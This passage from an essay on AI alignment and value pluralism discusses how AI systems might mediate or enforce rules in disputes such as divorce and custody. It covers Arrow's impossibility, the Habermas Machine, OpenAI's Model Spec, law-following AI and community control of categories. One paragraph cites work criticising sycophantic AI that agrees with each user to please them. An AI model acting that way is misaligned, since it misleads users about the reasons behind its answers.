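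King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports a separate argument that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that many competing systems could balance and correct one another. Competition would make a permanent winner less likely. But if a husband's system and a wife's system gave opposite rulings, the couple would be in the same position as Indira Gandhi's family, which had conflicting orders from two courts.

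Partial fairness may still be possible. The best-known impossibility result, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, by aashishreddy, reports Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit's reply that developers can still align a system with society to some extent within this constraint. Partial success can be useful, as it is in courts, where no system of family law satisfies everyone but some treat wives much better than others.

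### Mediation between people who disagree

An AI system might also help people reach their own agreement. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political or social question. A language model drafted many statements the group might endorse, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the statement that did best in a simulated vote. Members criticised it, and the system revised it using their criticisms.

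The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. Text analysis found that successful statements took account of dissenters while respecting the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar findings.

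The preference for the AI was modest, but even matching a human mediator at low cost would be valuable. The experiments are much weaker evidence about enforcement, because the participants were discussing public policy and did not risk losing a house or custody of a child. A husband who benefits from refusing a divorce has little reason to endorse any joint statement.

Later work has questioned whether a mediator should aim for agreement at all. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible. On this view, an assistant should not simply agree with each user, should be able to hold its position under pressure, and should let the user see whether it changed its answer for a good reason or to please them. This would matter in a divorce, where a friendly joint statement could hide that the wife had given up her maintenance to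 get her husband's consent.

Other researchers have had AI systems negotiate. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports 600 debates between two AI agents, one aligned with an ethical position and the other not, about how to divide scarce resources among eight patients. The debates covered 50 groups of patients, six ethical settings and two pairs of agents. In several cases both agents first proposed an unfair division but then agreed on a fair one. The results were worse when the standard was to give priority to the worst off, and one agent scored only 0.167.

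According to the paper, negotiation avoids Arrow's problem by finding compromises that make someone better off and nobody worse off. That helps when such a compromise exists. But the researchers also had to choose a standard of fairness, and an enforcer between communities would have to make the same contested choice.

A stronger objection, from *The Specification Trap* (2025), is that a system can consider several values without ranking them, but has to pick one option when it acts. It must then weight the values, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human, and asking a human every time is impractical. This objection is convincing for an enforcer. Even when parents share custody of a child, for example, someone has to decide how much time each gets and which religious holidays the child observes.

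### Limits written by a company

Companies currently write many of the limits on the models they train. OpenAI publishes the limits on its models in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants them to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's values to handle situations their instructions do not cover.

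Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the authority as layered. OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers, who build products on the models, can direct them within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one applies.

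This is a lot like communal law under a ruler. If a church builds a marriage-advice app on an OpenAI model, the church can tell the model to follow Catholic teaching, and a member can ask for anything the church's settings allow, but OpenAI's limits bind them both. The member can also switch to another app, which is much easier than leaving a church.

However, the content of the limits is not neutral. OpenAI defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Kymlicka's ideal of autonomy, which Kukathas did not want a state to impose. OpenAI also wants models to follow relevant social norms. These two aims could conflict if a girl asks a model about university and her community expects girls to marry at eighteen. Favouring her agency would be defensible, but the model would be taking a side.

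People can read the Model Spec before they rely on it, which is an advantage over many earlier limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "help shape". But OpenAI still writes the final text and has a commercial interest in what its models do. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers' choices of principles are often opaque and get too little public scrutiny.

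The document is also better at stating values than at resolving conflicts between them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. An enforcer would mostly see difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the revised text, according to ifeng's *OpenAI Updates the Model Spec* (2026).

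### Limits taken from public law

Kolt and colleagues would take more of the limits from law. Under one of their proposals, a system would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, so one that sells products would not make fraudulent claims about them. Their main reason is legitimacy, since laws in a democracy ideally come from transparent, publicly accountable institutions, which private companies are not. They call legal compliance a "lower bound" and expect developers to combine it with other safeguards.

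Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models already resemble judges because they interpret general rules and apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Legal scholars have long debated how to constrain judges who do this, and developers could borrow from their work. That work helps with applying a rule, but somebody still has to choose which community's rule to apply.

Developers would also have to decide which country's law a system should follow. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the location of the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected. Nearly all of these identify a place, which is not enough in a country with personal law. A system that correctly determined that Israeli or Lebanese law governed a divorce would still have to decide which community the spouses belonged to, and the spouses may disagree about that.

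Public law can also be partial. A law-abiding AI system in Malaysia would have directed Lina Joy to a sharia court for permission to leave Islam. A developer could add stronger protection for people who want to leave a religion, but that would again be the developer's own choice. Taking limits from law therefore helps more where the law is already fair to communities and dissenters.

### Who controls the categories

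Some critics want communities to help write the rules and to have authority over the terms in them. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that a system can offer many answers while its designers alone decide what counts as safety, harm or evidence. One of Mushkani's examples is a project to train an image generator to design inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared 13,462 images in 37,710 pairs, and the researchers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training data.

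People preferred the new model's images more often than the old model's, but often had no preference. Mushkani warns that a neutral answer may reflect ambiguity or a real disagreement, and that forcing it into a choice between two images loses this information. Egypt's identity cards had a similar fault when they gave Baha'is no option for their religion, however fairly clerks applied the rules.

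Mushkani accepts that any computer system has to simplify. Fixed categories are acceptable if they have a limited purpose, the designers explain them and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or get them changed. This is a reasonable standard, and it would have helped the Baha'is. But giving a community authority over categories can give its leaders more power. If the elders decide who counts as a member, they can keep a woman on the list after she has left. Dissenters therefore need their own right to challenge the categories.

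Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which all relevant stakeholders would negotiate. An enforcer would have different standards from a personal assistant, much as a judge has different duties from a lawyer. Deciding who takes part in the negotiation is difficult. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that even projects that call themselves pluralistic or collective can lack democratic legitimacy, partly because they could include a far wider range of values than people usually recognise.

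Hodel and Kotut's *AI Has No Rights* (2025) would require informed approval from stakeholders before a system affects them. It also proposes a complaint procedure for people who did not approve the system, or who find that it does something they did not approve. The complaint procedure is more promising for an enforcer, because requiring everyone's approval would let a husband block any system that might rule against him. If the system wrongly listed a woman as a member of a community, she could use the procedure to challenge the listing, provided that neither the community nor the company that built the system decided the complaint.
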